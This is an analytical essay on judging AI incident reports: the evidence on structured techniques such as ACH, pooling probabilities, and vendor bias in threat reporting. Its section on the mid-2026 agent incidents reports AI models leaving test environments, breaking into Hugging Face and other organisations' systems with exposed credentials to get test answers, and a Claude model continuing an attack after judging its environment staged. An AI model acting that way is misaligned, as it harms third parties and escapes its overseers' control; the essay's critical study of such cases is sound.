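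An analyst can often defend the effect of a piece of evidence more easily than the final percentages. With the original numbers, finding no victims is about a third as likely if criminals were using the tool as it is if researchers wrote it (0.3 ÷ 0.95). Whatever the priors, this finding therefore cuts the odds of criminal use, relative to a research prototype, to about a third of what they were. An analyst could report that reduction without claiming to know that the final figure is 46 per cent.

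*Bayesian Comparison of Covid Origins Hypotheses* (2026) makes similarly modest claims for Bayesian analysis in a much more contentious case. It says the method cannot remove uncertainty, or even fully remove subjective bias, but makes the steps transparent, so people can see exactly where they disagree. It also warns that very large factors for or against a hypothesis tend to come from simplified models that overlook variants of the hypotheses or errors in the data. The Bitcoin address above, for example, counts against criminal use by a factor of ten only if ESET identified the owner correctly and criminals rarely use placeholder addresses.

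Most AI incident reports do not need a full calculation, but it is worth estimating how probable the two or three most important pieces of evidence would be under each explanation. Heuer suggested this as an optional refinement of ACH, and it avoids the ambiguity of calling evidence "consistent" with an explanation.

### Explanations to consider for any AI incident

Five rival explanations come up often enough that an AI incident report should normally consider them all.

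| Rival explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software error | The failure also occurs with the AI component switched off | Logs in which the model issues the harmful command |
| Human action credited to AI | Login records or messages that show a person doing or directing the work | A complete record of the agent's instructions, with no such direction |
| Test or demonstration | Placeholder details, or a researcher who can prove authorship | Real victims or payments |
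| Fabricated transcript | No trace of the exchange in complete developer logs | Developer logs that match it |
| A prompt that asked for the behaviour | A request in the hidden settings or earlier messages | The same behaviour when investigators run the model without the request |

PromptLock, a ransomware prototype built by NYU researchers, shows that a test can still be mistaken for an attack after a correction has been published. OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025) correctly classes the event as a hazard, not an incident. But the OECD's model labelled two of the five articles in the entry as incidents. One of them dates from 6 September, three days after ESET's correction, and was labelled an incident on the grounds that the use of AI in the ransomware "directly causes harm".

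The case also involved prompts that asked for the behaviour. ESET wrote in its press release that the AI "autonomously decides" which files to search, copy or encrypt. The model did make those choices while the program ran, but the NYU researchers had written the prompts that set it to work on a ransomware attack. The prototype is evidence that a model can carry out such an attack when asked, but not that it would start one unprompted.

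The five explanations can overlap, as they did with PromptLock, which was both a demonstration and a response to prompts. An analyst therefore cannot use them directly as columns in an ACH matrix or as hypotheses in Bayes' rule. They are a checklist for finding possibilities, which the analyst must then turn into mutually exclusive hypotheses. A short incident summary may have room only for the strongest rival and the main evidence against it.

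## Whether structured techniques improve accuracy

ACH and the key assumptions check are structured analytic techniques, step-by-step procedures meant to make an analyst's reasoning explicit and less biased. Intelligence agencies in the US and Britain have taught them for years, but researchers have run only about half a dozen experiments comparing ACH with working without it, and even fewer on most other techniques. The results for ACH are mostly disappointing.

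### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Besides criticising ACH's arithmetic, Mandel and colleagues tested the technique on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who had 14 months' experience on average. Half of them, chosen at random, took a half-day course in ACH and then had to use it on a problem. The other half could tackle the same problem however they liked, and took the course afterwards.

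The analysts had to judge which of four invented tribes a detainee belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and had 12 clues, such as whether the man had a job or wore traditional clothing. They also knew how common each trait was in each tribe, and could assume that the man had told the truth. Bayes' rule gives the correct probabilities if the clues are independent of one another within each tribe.

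| | Acanda | Bango | Conda | Dengo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of population | 5% | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| Correct probability | 8% | 15% | 46% | 31% |

Mandel and colleagues scored the analysts by **mean absolute error**, the average gap between an analyst's four probabilities and the correct ones. The average error was 26 percentage points in the ACH group and 21 in the other group. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance in samples this small, so the experiment doesn't prove that ACH does harm. But it also shows no sign of a benefit, and the ACH group was not significantly better at ranking the tribes.

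ACH did help analysts recognise useful evidence. The ACH group's ratings of how useful each clue was had an average correlation of 0.68 with the clues' real value, compared with 0.17 for the group without ACH. Analysts in the group without ACH who rated the clues well also tended to give more accurate probabilities, but this link was almost absent in the ACH group. Mandel and colleagues suspect that ACH users identified the best evidence but lost the benefit when they combined it, because the technique ignores supporting evidence.

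Neither group did well. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100 per cent, but the average total was 177 per cent with ACH and 154 per cent without. An analyst who gave every tribe 25 per cent would have been off by only 13.5 points, and one who repeated the population shares and ignored the 12 clues would have been off by 9.5. Mandel and colleagues acknowledge that the answers contained very little information about which tribes were more likely, which made it harder to detect any difference between the groups.

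### Making judgments coherent and pooling them

Mandel and colleagues also tried correcting the answers afterwards. Probabilities are **coherent** if they obey the rules of probability, such as adding up to 100 per cent across a complete set of explanations that exclude one another. If they don't, anyone can fix the total with the smallest possible adjustment, usually by taking the same number of points off each. **Pooling** means averaging several people's answers.

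Two invented analysts show how this works in the tribe problem.

| | Acanda | Bango | Conda | Dengo | Total | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 8 | 15 | 46 | 31 | 100 | |
| Analyst 1 | 20 | 50 | 60 | 30 | 160 | 15.5 |
| Analyst 1, made coherent | 5 | 35 | 45 | 15 | 100 | 10 |
| Analyst 2 | 40 | 20 | 50 | 50 | 160 | 15 |
| Analyst 2, made coherent | 25 | 5 | 35 | 35 | 100 | 10.5 |
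| Average of the two coherent answers | 15 | 20 | 40 | 25 | 100 | 6 |

Both totals are 60 points too high, so each of the four numbers comes down by 15. Averaging then helps because the analysts' remaining mistakes partly cancel out. For example, Analyst 1 still rates Bango much too high, while Analyst 2 rates it too low.

For the 50 real analysts, making the answers coherent cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Pooling all 50 coherent answers cut it to 9, 61 per cent below the original error. Pooling answers from only three analysts gave much of the same benefit. Dividing each probability by the total, which anyone can do on a calculator, worked slightly better than subtraction, with an average error of 13 points before pooling. Once the answers were coherent, the difference between the ACH group and the other group almost disappeared.

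The 61 per cent reduction in error is less impressive than it sounds, because pooling reduced error by a similar amount when Mandel and colleagues put random numbers through the same process. This happens because the average of many random answers approaches 25 per cent for each tribe. The pooled answer of 50 trained analysts was also hardly better than the population shares alone. However, larger groups of analysts ranked the tribes more accurately, a benefit that pooling random numbers would not produce.

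*Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* also provides some support from outside this experiment. It reports that making probabilities coherent always improved accuracy, both for real forecasts and for events with known distributions.

### How analysts used ACH in practice

*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examines what the same 50 analysts wrote while working on the tribe problem. The two papers describe one experiment, so they don't count as two independent findings against ACH.

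| What the analyst did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Considered how well the clues separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked whether the conclusion would survive a change in assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

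The totals in the right-hand column vary because some analysts showed too little of their work to assess. Guessing would have produced about six correct answers in each group.

Only five of the 25 ACH users followed the rule of counting only contradictory evidence. Nineteen also counted supporting evidence, which is probably better reasoning but isn't ACH. The experiment therefore arguably tested ACH as people use it after a half-day course, not ACH done properly. But the results of the course are what matter to an organisation deciding whether to put its staff through one.

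### Confirmation bias

Heuer designed ACH largely to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A technique could reduce people's confirmation bias without measurably improving their accuracy on a particular problem.

Lehner and others ran an early test of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) for MITRE, a US research organisation, and published it in a journal in 2008. They gave participants evidence in stages to see whether people who favoured an explanation at the start read later evidence as supporting it. ACH reduced this tendency in people with no analytic experience but not in those with experience, partly because the experienced group was less biased to begin with. The study had only 24 participants divided among four conditions, and some of those meant to work without ACH already knew the technique, so the results are weak evidence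 for or against ACH.

Later experiments were less encouraging. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) cites Whitesmith's 2019 finding that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor order effects, in which people interpret evidence differently depending on when they receive it. Order effects could easily distort an AI incident investigation, because the developer's statement may be the first detailed account anyone reads.

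In 2020, Maegherman and others gave 191 law students a case against a suspect and let them choose what further evidence to collect. Students trained in ACH and students who had only read about cognitive bias both chose more questions that could clear the suspect than could incriminate him. The two groups also rated his guilt similarly. Only about a third of the ACH group reported using the matrix.

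Professional analysts may not need as much help with confirmation bias as Heuer assumed. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues gave 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets problems in which different ways of weighing evidence led to different answers. Forty-one weighed evidence for and against each explanation. Twelve relied only on supporting evidence, and nine only on contradictory evidence, as ACH recommends. Those nine were the least likely to change their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed, although nine people are too few to prove much.

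### Changing the format

The same paper reports a test of the ACH matrix itself on 161 staff and students at a British university. Participants received the same evidence in one of three layouts: the usual matrix, with explanations in columns and evidence in rows; the matrix turned on its side; or a paragraph of text for each explanation. People with the sideways matrix were significantly less likely to rely only on supporting evidence. The usual matrix had no such advantage over plain text.

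Dhami and colleagues suggest that it is easier to read across a row and finish with one explanation before starting the next. Their participants were mostly young students, and nobody has yet repeated the comparison with working analysts. Still, swapping a table's rows and columns takes almost no effort.

Another experiment, funded by the US intelligence agencies' research arm, tested how much structure people need. American online workers with university degrees solved problems in a web application either without help, with a technique that had a fixed order of steps, or with a more flexible tool called TRACE. TRACE users produced the best reasoning. This suggests that rigid steps may be part of the problem with techniques like ACH, but the evidence is inconclusive. The fixed technique was not really ACH, because it had no matrix and counted supporting evidence, and well-argued answers can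 still be wrong.

### When AI models apply the techniques

An incident team might now ask an AI model to go through the steps instead. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 988 cases from six fields. The cases included 146 IT failures and 103 US safety investigations, so they are closer to AI incidents than a problem about invented tribes is. The researchers removed the conclusions from each source document and asked the models to propose explanations worth investigating. In one version, the models could choose from 12 structured techniques, including ACH.

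Another AI model compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers turned its verdicts into ratings. The techniques raised the rating of Kimi K2.5, the weakest model, by 88 points but lowered that of Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest, by nearly 60. These changes are substantial, given that about 365 points separated the best and worst models without the techniques. However, there was almost no correlation between a model's original rating and the change, so the techniques did not simply help weak models and hurt strong ones.

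Zhong and colleagues identify "candidate compression" as one way the techniques can fail. The model ends up with too few possible explanations, which would be a serious fault early in an investigation. The ratings measured the quality of the explanations, not whether they were correct, and newer models may respond differently. A team that wants a model to use these techniques should first compare the model's answers with and without them on a few old cases.

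### The favourable review and its critics

The most positive assessment comes from Coulthart, whose dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, covers 12 techniques. A random sample of more than 2,000 studies suggested moderate to strong evidence for three of them: ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy, in which someone deliberately argues against the prevailing view. In a 2017 review, Coulthart concluded that ACH had "a highly credible evidence base".

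Mandel and colleagues call that conclusion unwarranted because the studies of ACH up to then had small samples and often lacked a suitable control group, and nearly all of them measured something other than accuracy. Mandel and colleagues have the better case on ACH, since the larger randomised experiments, published after Coulthart's review, found no benefit. Coulthart's own research also counts against the central rule of ACH, because it found that weighing evidence seemed to matter more than looking for contradictions. An experiment with 21 graduate students suggested the same.

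The critics are not entirely independent of one another, because Mandel or Dhami helped write most of the unfavourable studies. Whitesmith's work and the experiment with law students therefore provide valuable outside support.

Artner, Girven and Bruce's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* mentions an experiment from 2000 with results more favourable to structured methods. Analysts at US military intelligence centres became markedly more accurate in one of two tests of structured hypothesis testing, but their accuracy hardly changed in the other. Artner and colleagues are less positive than Coulthart about devil's advocacy. They cite studies in which it did not necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions, and sometimes made them more confident in the view they already held.

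In a pilot study at RAND, a US research organisation, Artner and colleagues read 63 intelligence papers from 2013 and 2014, 18 of which showed some use of structured techniques. Those 18 generally considered a wider range of outcomes than the rest, which tended to predict that current trends would continue. The papers based on assumption checks were especially clear about which statements were assumptions.

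The pilot did not examine whether the papers turned out to be right. Analysts also chose when to use the techniques, so they may have used them on topics that already called for several scenarios or on papers they had more time to write. Artner and colleagues present the study as a trial run for a larger one and draw no firm conclusions from it.

In *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011), a National Research Council committee of scientists advising the US intelligence community wanted agencies to judge every method by its scientific plausibility and its performance in conditions as close as possible to those analysts face. The committee also warned that filling an ACH matrix with far-fetched explanations can make the analyst's favourite look stronger than it is.

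### Transparency, review and teamwork

Supporters of structured techniques often reply that accuracy is the wrong test. Heuer argued in 2009 that researchers should judge the techniques by the quality of the analysis, since even good analysts will sometimes be wrong. On this view, the techniques are worth having because they let readers follow the reasoning, help reviewers find mistakes and give teams a way to discuss disagreements.

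The evidence on transparency is mixed. Artner and colleagues found the reasoning easier to follow in papers that used structured techniques, but most of the papers with alternative scenarios did not explain how the analysts had arrived at the scenarios. In the tribe experiment, nine of the 25 ACH users reached a conclusion that didn't match their own matrix. Publishing those matrices would have misled readers about how the nine reached their conclusions.

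A reviewer who had both the matrix and the conclusion could have noticed the mismatch, which is an argument for keeping working notes. But none of the ACH experiments described here tested whether reviewers catch more errors when they have a matrix. The nearest evidence is a study of 20 students, summarised by Dhami and colleagues, and it supports writing down assumptions more than it supports ACH. Students who used a version of ACH that prompted them to write out their premises and answer critical questions were more explicit about their assumptions than students who used ordinary ACH, and their reasoning was easier to repeat.

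Most experiments have tested people working alone, so they could have missed a benefit to teams. Convertino and others studied nine groups of three students in 2008. All the groups used a collaborative version of ACH, so the study can't show whether the technique helped. Confirmation bias persisted in every group and was stronger when the members started with similar beliefs, which suggests that choosing people who disagree may be more useful than giving like-minded people a matrix. Coulthart similarly found that conflict tends to improve analysis, and that meeting face to face makes groups less creative.

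The defence is reasonable, but supporters have done little to test it. Under this defence, a company's threat report could mention ACH to show how its analysts organised their evidence, but not as a reason to believe the conclusion.

### Techniques and reporting standards

The experiments compared ways of reaching a judgment, so their results are not evidence against the reporting standards in ICD 203. Its rules on describing sources, labelling inferences and stating likelihood cover how to present a judgment, and analysts can follow them without using a structured technique. For example, they can still tell readers which parts of a report came from a log and which are guesses. They can also meet the standard on alternatives without a matrix.

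*Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* similarly expresses doubt about ACH but firmly supports numerical probabilities. Good evidence that numbers communicate better than words comes from experiments separate from those on ACH. The ACH experiments did not test whether labelling inferences helps readers, so the case for labelling has to rest on other grounds.

Stating probabilities also made the most successful correction possible, because Mandel and colleagues could see from the numbers that the analysts' totals were too high and fix them. If three analysts write "likely", "possible" and "cannot be ruled out", nobody can check whether their judgments are coherent or average them.

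### From the laboratory to an AI incident

An analyst investigating an AI incident rarely has base rates like the population shares in the tribe problem. Nobody knows, for example, what percentage of strange agent behaviour comes from hidden instructions. The evidence may also be incomplete or false. Mandel and colleagues argue that if ACH doesn't help with a neat problem, there is no good reason to expect it to help with a messy one.

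Karvetski and Mandel tested part of this argument with messier evidence. They gave 227 Canadian university graduates six cases about a criminal suspect. The evidence used words such as "likely", and some of it came from informants with Admiralty code grades. The cases had no known correct answer, so the researchers checked whether participants' judgments were coherent and agreed with their own readings of the evidence. ACH gave no advantage on any of the tests. Its users also tended to treat evidence as favouring one explanation when it favoured both equally.

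They also describe an earlier experiment in which ACH users tended to rate two clues that always occurred together as if they were independent, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. Analysts could make the same mistake with an AI incident if their matrix had one row for the developer's statement and another for a news story based on it. In that experiment, pooled judgments were also more accurate before people used ACH than after.

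However, results on an easy problem may not carry over to hard ones. The tribe problem came with all four possible answers and all 12 clues, so it could not test whether ACH helps people think of explanations they would otherwise miss or look for evidence they don't have. Investigators of AI incidents have to do both. With PromptLock, a large part of the problem was thinking of the possibility that it was a research project. The tribe problem also put ACH at a disadvantage because its base rates were known and very unequal, and ACH ignores base rates. Ignoring them does less harm to accuracy when investigators have none to use.

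Pooling estimates should also improve accuracy for AI incidents if the analysts make different mistakes. If they have all read the same misleading company summary, they will probably make the same mistake, and averaging won't remove it. An average can also hide serious disagreement, because estimates of 10, 50 and 90 per cent have the same average as three estimates of 50 per cent. A report should therefore give the range as well as the average.

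On this evidence, an incident team could adopt the following procedure without much expense:

1. Have three people list possible explanations separately, then combine the lists into a set that doesn't overlap. Add "something else" to cover anything they missed.
2. Look for a base rate, such as how many similar reports in the past turned out to be tests or hoaxes. If there isn't one, record that.
3. Have each person write down a probability for every explanation before hearing the others' estimates.
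4. Divide each person's probabilities by their total if they don't add up to 100 per cent, then average across the three people.
5. Discuss the largest disagreements, and keep the original estimates even if people change their minds.
6. Identify which assumption or piece of evidence would change the conclusion if it turned out to be wrong.

Steps 3 and 4 have the best experimental support. Step 2 rests mainly on Bayes' rule and on the tribe problem, where the population shares alone would have been more accurate than most of the analysts' answers. The other steps are precautions that take little effort and have less evidence. A team that likes the ACH matrix can still use one for its notes, preferably with the explanations in rows, but should leave out the totals.

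## Bias when the reporting organisation has a product to sell

Much of what the public knows about AI misuse comes from companies that sell AI models or protection against attackers. These companies can give readers the wrong impression without publishing anything false. If every analyst has read the same slanted account, pooling their estimates can't correct it.

### Where the bias comes from

Vendor reporting is biased partly because each vendor sees only some of the threat activity. An AI developer can study how people use its own models, but not how they use a competitor's model or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately. A security company mainly sees its customers' networks. If most of its customers are banks, it will mostly see attacks on banks, even if attackers target other sectors just as often.

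The vendor then chooses which cases to publish. Anthropic favours notable and novel ones, so someone who took them as typical would overestimate the skill of the average misuser. A vendor also chooses how to frame each case, and "the model broke into a company's servers" and "a contractor left a test connected to the internet" can describe the same event. It can also withhold details of a published case, such as how long the activity went on before anyone noticed. Some omissions protect customers and others protect the vendor, and an outsider often can't tell which.

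AI developers can benefit from reporting that spies misused a model, because the report advertises the model's capability and the developer's alertness in catching them. Reporting that a model misbehaved on its own exposes the developer to lawsuits and regulatory action. We should therefore expect developers to publish reports of misuse more readily than reports of misbehaviour, unless the law requires both. Some events create both incentives, such as a model escaping from a security test, which is a safety failure but also demonstrates hacking ability. Security companies have a simpler incentive, since they generally sell more when the threat seems bigger.

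### The 80 per cent ransomware claim

A working paper on ransomware shows how a vendor's statistic can go wrong. In *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) wrote that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". Two of the four authors worked at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two at Safe Security, which sells software for estimating cyber risk.

The paper labelled eight ransomware groups as AI users and then counted every attack by those groups. LockBit had 815 attacks in 2024, RansomHub 548 and Akira 314, and the other five brought the total to 2,272, or 80.8 per cent of the 2,811 attacks recorded. This method requires no evidence that any particular attack involved AI, so if one LockBit member had once used a chatbot to edit a ransom note, all 815 LockBit attacks would count towards the total.

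If AI played a part in one in ten of the 2,272 attacks, that would be about 227, or 8 per cent of the total.

The evidence for the labels was also thin. For Akira, Siegel and colleagues cite an article warning that the group was "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", a forecast for the year after the attacks they counted. Only FunkSec's cited source has a title describing AI-powered ransomware that already existed, and FunkSec was the smallest of the eight groups, with 74 attacks, or 2.6 per cent of the total. Elsewhere they credit the older malware Emotet and Ryuk with "AI-like features" and list WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks from 2017, as AI-powered, although automated malware can spread by itself without AI.

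The paper gives 2,811 as the total number of recorded ransomware events in 2023 and 2024, but that is exactly the sum of the 2024 attacks by ten groups in one of its later tables. The total therefore seems to leave out every other ransomware group in the world. Eight of the ten are the supposed AI users, and the other two, Play and Medusa, account for the remaining 539 attacks. The table's title describes all ten as "AI associated", which would make the share 100 per cent. With a complete total, the hypothetical 8 per cent would be lower still.

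The wording became stronger as the figure spread. Siegel and colleagues attribute the attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI" in their section on statistics, which at least makes clear that the label applies to the groups. Safe Security's *Emerging Threats in Cybersecurity* turns this into AI "automating over 80% of ransomware operations", on a page that ends by offering a product demonstration. Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, on a security news site, that the attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence".

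Safe Security sells a product that estimates how likely each threat group is to attack a customer. The company says a rise in LockBit's activity can immediately raise the modelled risk for every affected organisation. This commercial interest doesn't prove that anyone inflated the figure on purpose, but people are less likely to check a number that suits them.

Security researchers checked the paper. Kevin Beaumont, who said he monitored many of the groups himself, called the findings "almost complete nonsense", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. MIT Sloan then replaced the paper with a note saying it was being updated. Techzine reported that the school also gave its blog post about the paper a more neutral title, and that critics saw a possible conflict of interest because two MIT professors sat on the board of Safe Security, which funded the collaboration. The paper's title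 page discloses that two authors worked at Safe Security, but it doesn't mention the board seats or the funding.

Siegel replied that the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware is increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it" and that companies can prepare now. He may well be right about the increase, but if nobody has yet found a way to measure it, the paper had no basis for its 80 per cent figure. Siegel promised an updated version, but none appears to have followed.

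The data would have supported a much duller claim:

Ten ransomware groups carried out 2,811 recorded attacks in 2024. Eight of these groups may have used AI for some purpose, and those eight carried out 2,272 of the attacks. The number of attacks in which anyone used AI is unknown.

### What security companies leave out

The ransomware paper exaggerated a threat, but commercial reporting can also miss threats. The best evidence for this comes from ordinary hacking. In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay collected 700 public reports on targeted digital attacks from 2009 to 2018, 629 by security companies and 71 by independent research centres. They argue that companies publish such reports mainly as marketing, and so prefer to report attacks that involve a novel technique, a notorious attacker and a victim who resembles a potential customer. If so, attacks on activists,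 journalists and charities should get little coverage, because these groups can rarely afford expensive protection.

| How the 629 company reports treat attacks on civil society | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Main focus | 22 | 4% |
| Secondary focus | 30 | 5% |
| Passing mention | 30 | 5% |
| No mention | 547 | 87% |

Company attributions were also skewed towards three countries. When companies attributed attacks on civil society to a state, they named China, Russia or Iran in 35 of 40 cases. The independent centres attributed six campaigns to those three countries and 11 to other governments, including those of Ethiopia, Mexico and Saudi Arabia. Only eight company reports tracked the use of commercial spyware against particular targets. By 2018, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had detected infrastructure for such spyware in 51 countries.

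These figures cannot show how large the gap is, because nobody knows what share of all attacks hit civil society. Maschmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the independent centres also choose their cases and favour civil society. Deibert directs Citizen Lab, whose reports supplied all three of the paper's case studies. The gap may also have an innocent cause, because the companies have fewer chances to see attacks on activists if activists don't buy their products.

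Limited visibility doesn't seem to be the only reason company reports leave out civil society, though. None of the five company reports on the hacking group Tropic Trooper mentioned that it targeted civil society. One of them, by Trend Micro, listed a domain called "tibetnews" among its indicators of compromise without discussing what that implied about the victims. Another, by PwC, quoted Citizen Lab's research on the group but left out the Tibetan activists the group had targeted. Of 57 company reports on APT28, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence, 15 mentioned civil society. Yet when the security company SecureWorks counted the targets of one of the group's phishing campaigns in 2016, civil society made up 36 per cent. In these cases, at least some of the information was available, and companies either left it out or did not follow it up.

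Maschmeyer and colleagues call these failures of omission and don't accuse companies of actively discriminating against anyone. AI threat reports could easily have the same gap. A pensioner who loses money to a cloned voice is not a potential customer for corporate security software, and the scam may not be novel enough for an AI developer to publish as a case study. Anyone could test this by sorting the victims in several years of AI companies' reports, as the researchers did for hacking.

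### The mid-2026 agent incidents

In July 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI agents had acted on other people's systems without permission during security tests. The parties had different interests to protect, so their accounts are useful to compare.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was the victim in the best-known case. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company did not yet know which model the agent used. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agent had run on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills with some safeguards reduced, and the models had left the test environment and broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

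The two companies corroborate each other on the break-in itself, because each could examine its own systems. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the victim's later account, covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. But readers rely on OpenAI for information about which safeguards were off and for the judgment that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test. The recovered actions are consistent with that judgment but can't establish it, so an analyst following ICD 203 would mark it as an inference and consider other explanations for the behaviour.

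Each company also credits itself with detecting the activity. Hugging Face says its AI-assisted monitoring flagged it, and OpenAI says its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI's staff might have seen something odd without connecting it to Hugging Face. OpenAI did not date the discovery in that post, so readers could not tell how long its models had been active before anyone there knew.

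OpenAI and Hugging Face each responded to the same break-in by recommending something it offers, though both recommendations may be sound. OpenAI described "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", and encouraged defenders to apply for access to its models. Hugging Face had found that commercial models refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It used an open-weight model instead and advised others to have one ready. Hosting open-weight models is a large part of its business.

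A week after its first post, OpenAI added that the models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, and a few more during other tests. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI knew this on 21 July, but because it dated the update, readers can at least see what changed.

Anthropic disclosed its own cases in late July. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a commentary by the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The prompts had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a testing partner's environment was connected by mistake. Anthropic called this a misunderstanding with the partner, which is probably a fair account of how the connection came about but explains less about what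 the model did next. In one case, Claude recognised in its written reasoning that a step would be a real attack if it took place on the real internet, then decided that the environment was staged and went ahead.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sells no models, but it has a reputation as a careful tester to protect. AISI traced the 19 unsanctioned actions in its July tests to 10 of 122 runs of one security challenge. Two were by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest by Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI reported containing the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity lasted from 25 to 28 July, according to the technical paper that Willison quotes, so the hour covers only AISI's response. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no real-world harm.

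OpenAI gave the same count in its post about the AISI tests, but said only that models from "another lab" took the other 17 actions. IST gives Mythos 5's share as 15 of 17, which doesn't match AISI's figures, although IST has no obvious motive to get the number wrong.

| Organisation | What it had to protect | What it disclosed against its own interest |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Customers' trust in its security | An intruder reached internal data and credentials |
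| OpenAI | Its legal position and its reputation for safety | Its own models did it, and they entered accounts elsewhere |
| Anthropic | The same | Its models reached three organisations' real systems |
| AISI | Its standing as a tester | Its own design choices helped to make the behaviour possible |

The statements in the last column deserve more trust than the rest, because organisations rarely invent facts that embarrass them. The AISI admission comes from Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. But an organisation can also admit a smaller fault, such as misconfiguring a test, to draw attention away from a bigger one, such as its model continuing after recognising that it should stop.

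### The cost of dismissing vendors

After Anthropic reported on an espionage campaign in November 2025, the research and advisory company Forrester published *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem*. It argues that security teams will miss real warnings if they dismiss AI vendors' reports as hype, because only the companies that run AI models can see how attackers use them. Forrester still writes of these reports, "It is marketing", because they are designed to show that the vendor detected the attack, stepped in and fixed the problem.

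The Hugging Face case largely supports Forrester. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events and still could not name the model, but OpenAI could. If OpenAI had kept quiet, outsiders might have gone on blaming a criminal with an open-weight model, one of the possibilities Hugging Face had raised. However, Hugging Face detected the agent, stopped it and worked out what it had touched without OpenAI's help.

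Forrester also suggests that security managers use the disclosures "as ammo" to win bigger budgets. So the people who pass a vendor's claims on to company boards may have their own reasons to prefer the alarming version.

### An outside check on Mythos

Outsiders can sometimes test a vendor's claim without seeing its private records. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a leap in the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations the model to help them secure their software. Sceptics suspected the claim was hype. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and divided the claim into two parts.

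The evidence on exploiting flaws was strong. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen tests into one index and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of three to 13 months. Some sceptics had compared rival models with an early version that was weaker than the one Anthropic released to its partners. Others had used tests on which the best models already scored near the maximum and so could not differ by much.

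The claim about finding flaws was harder to judge. Records of serious flaws at 21 notable organisations were 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, heavily audited software for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it beat earlier tools. Curl is an unusually hard test because other AI tools had already searched it, so the result is weak evidence about neglected software.

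Epoch AI concluded that the advance in exploiting flaws was real but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Its check was not fully independent, because some of the scores came from Anthropic and other companies with products to sell. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* adds support from AISI's own tests, which showed a step up over earlier models in a field where performance was already improving rapidly.

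Epoch AI could do this because other people had run Mythos Preview on public tests and their own code. An outsider would need the account logs to check one of Anthropic's espionage cases.

### Remedies

Disclosing interests takes little effort and should be routine. Disclosures should cover employers, funders, board seats and any product that would sell better if readers believed the findings. Standard declarations can miss relevant interests. Maschmeyer and colleagues declare no conflicts of interest, although the notes on contributors give Deibert's post at Citizen Lab. A university group has no product to sell, but it gains if readers decide that its kind of research is neglected. Disclosure also doesn't correct errors. The ransomware figure would have been just as wrong if it had been published with a complete list of the authors' ties to Safe Security.

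Sharing evidence with a third party does more to support claims that depend on private logs. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to help validate what the models had done on its own network and on Hugging Face's. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to assess the models' behaviour, and said that both would publish the terms and scope of their work along with their findings. Readers need those terms to know what each review covers. According to IST, METR made clear that its review would be brief and answer specific questions, and would not fully investigate the root cause. Rescana lists METR's review as published on 26 August, the same day as a follow-up post by OpenAI.

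An outside reviewer who sees only the cases a vendor chose to publish cannot tell whether they are typical. The vendor could let the reviewer draw a random sample from all the cases it investigated, including those it closed without publishing. Without identifying any customers, the reviewer could then report how the published cases differ from the rest.

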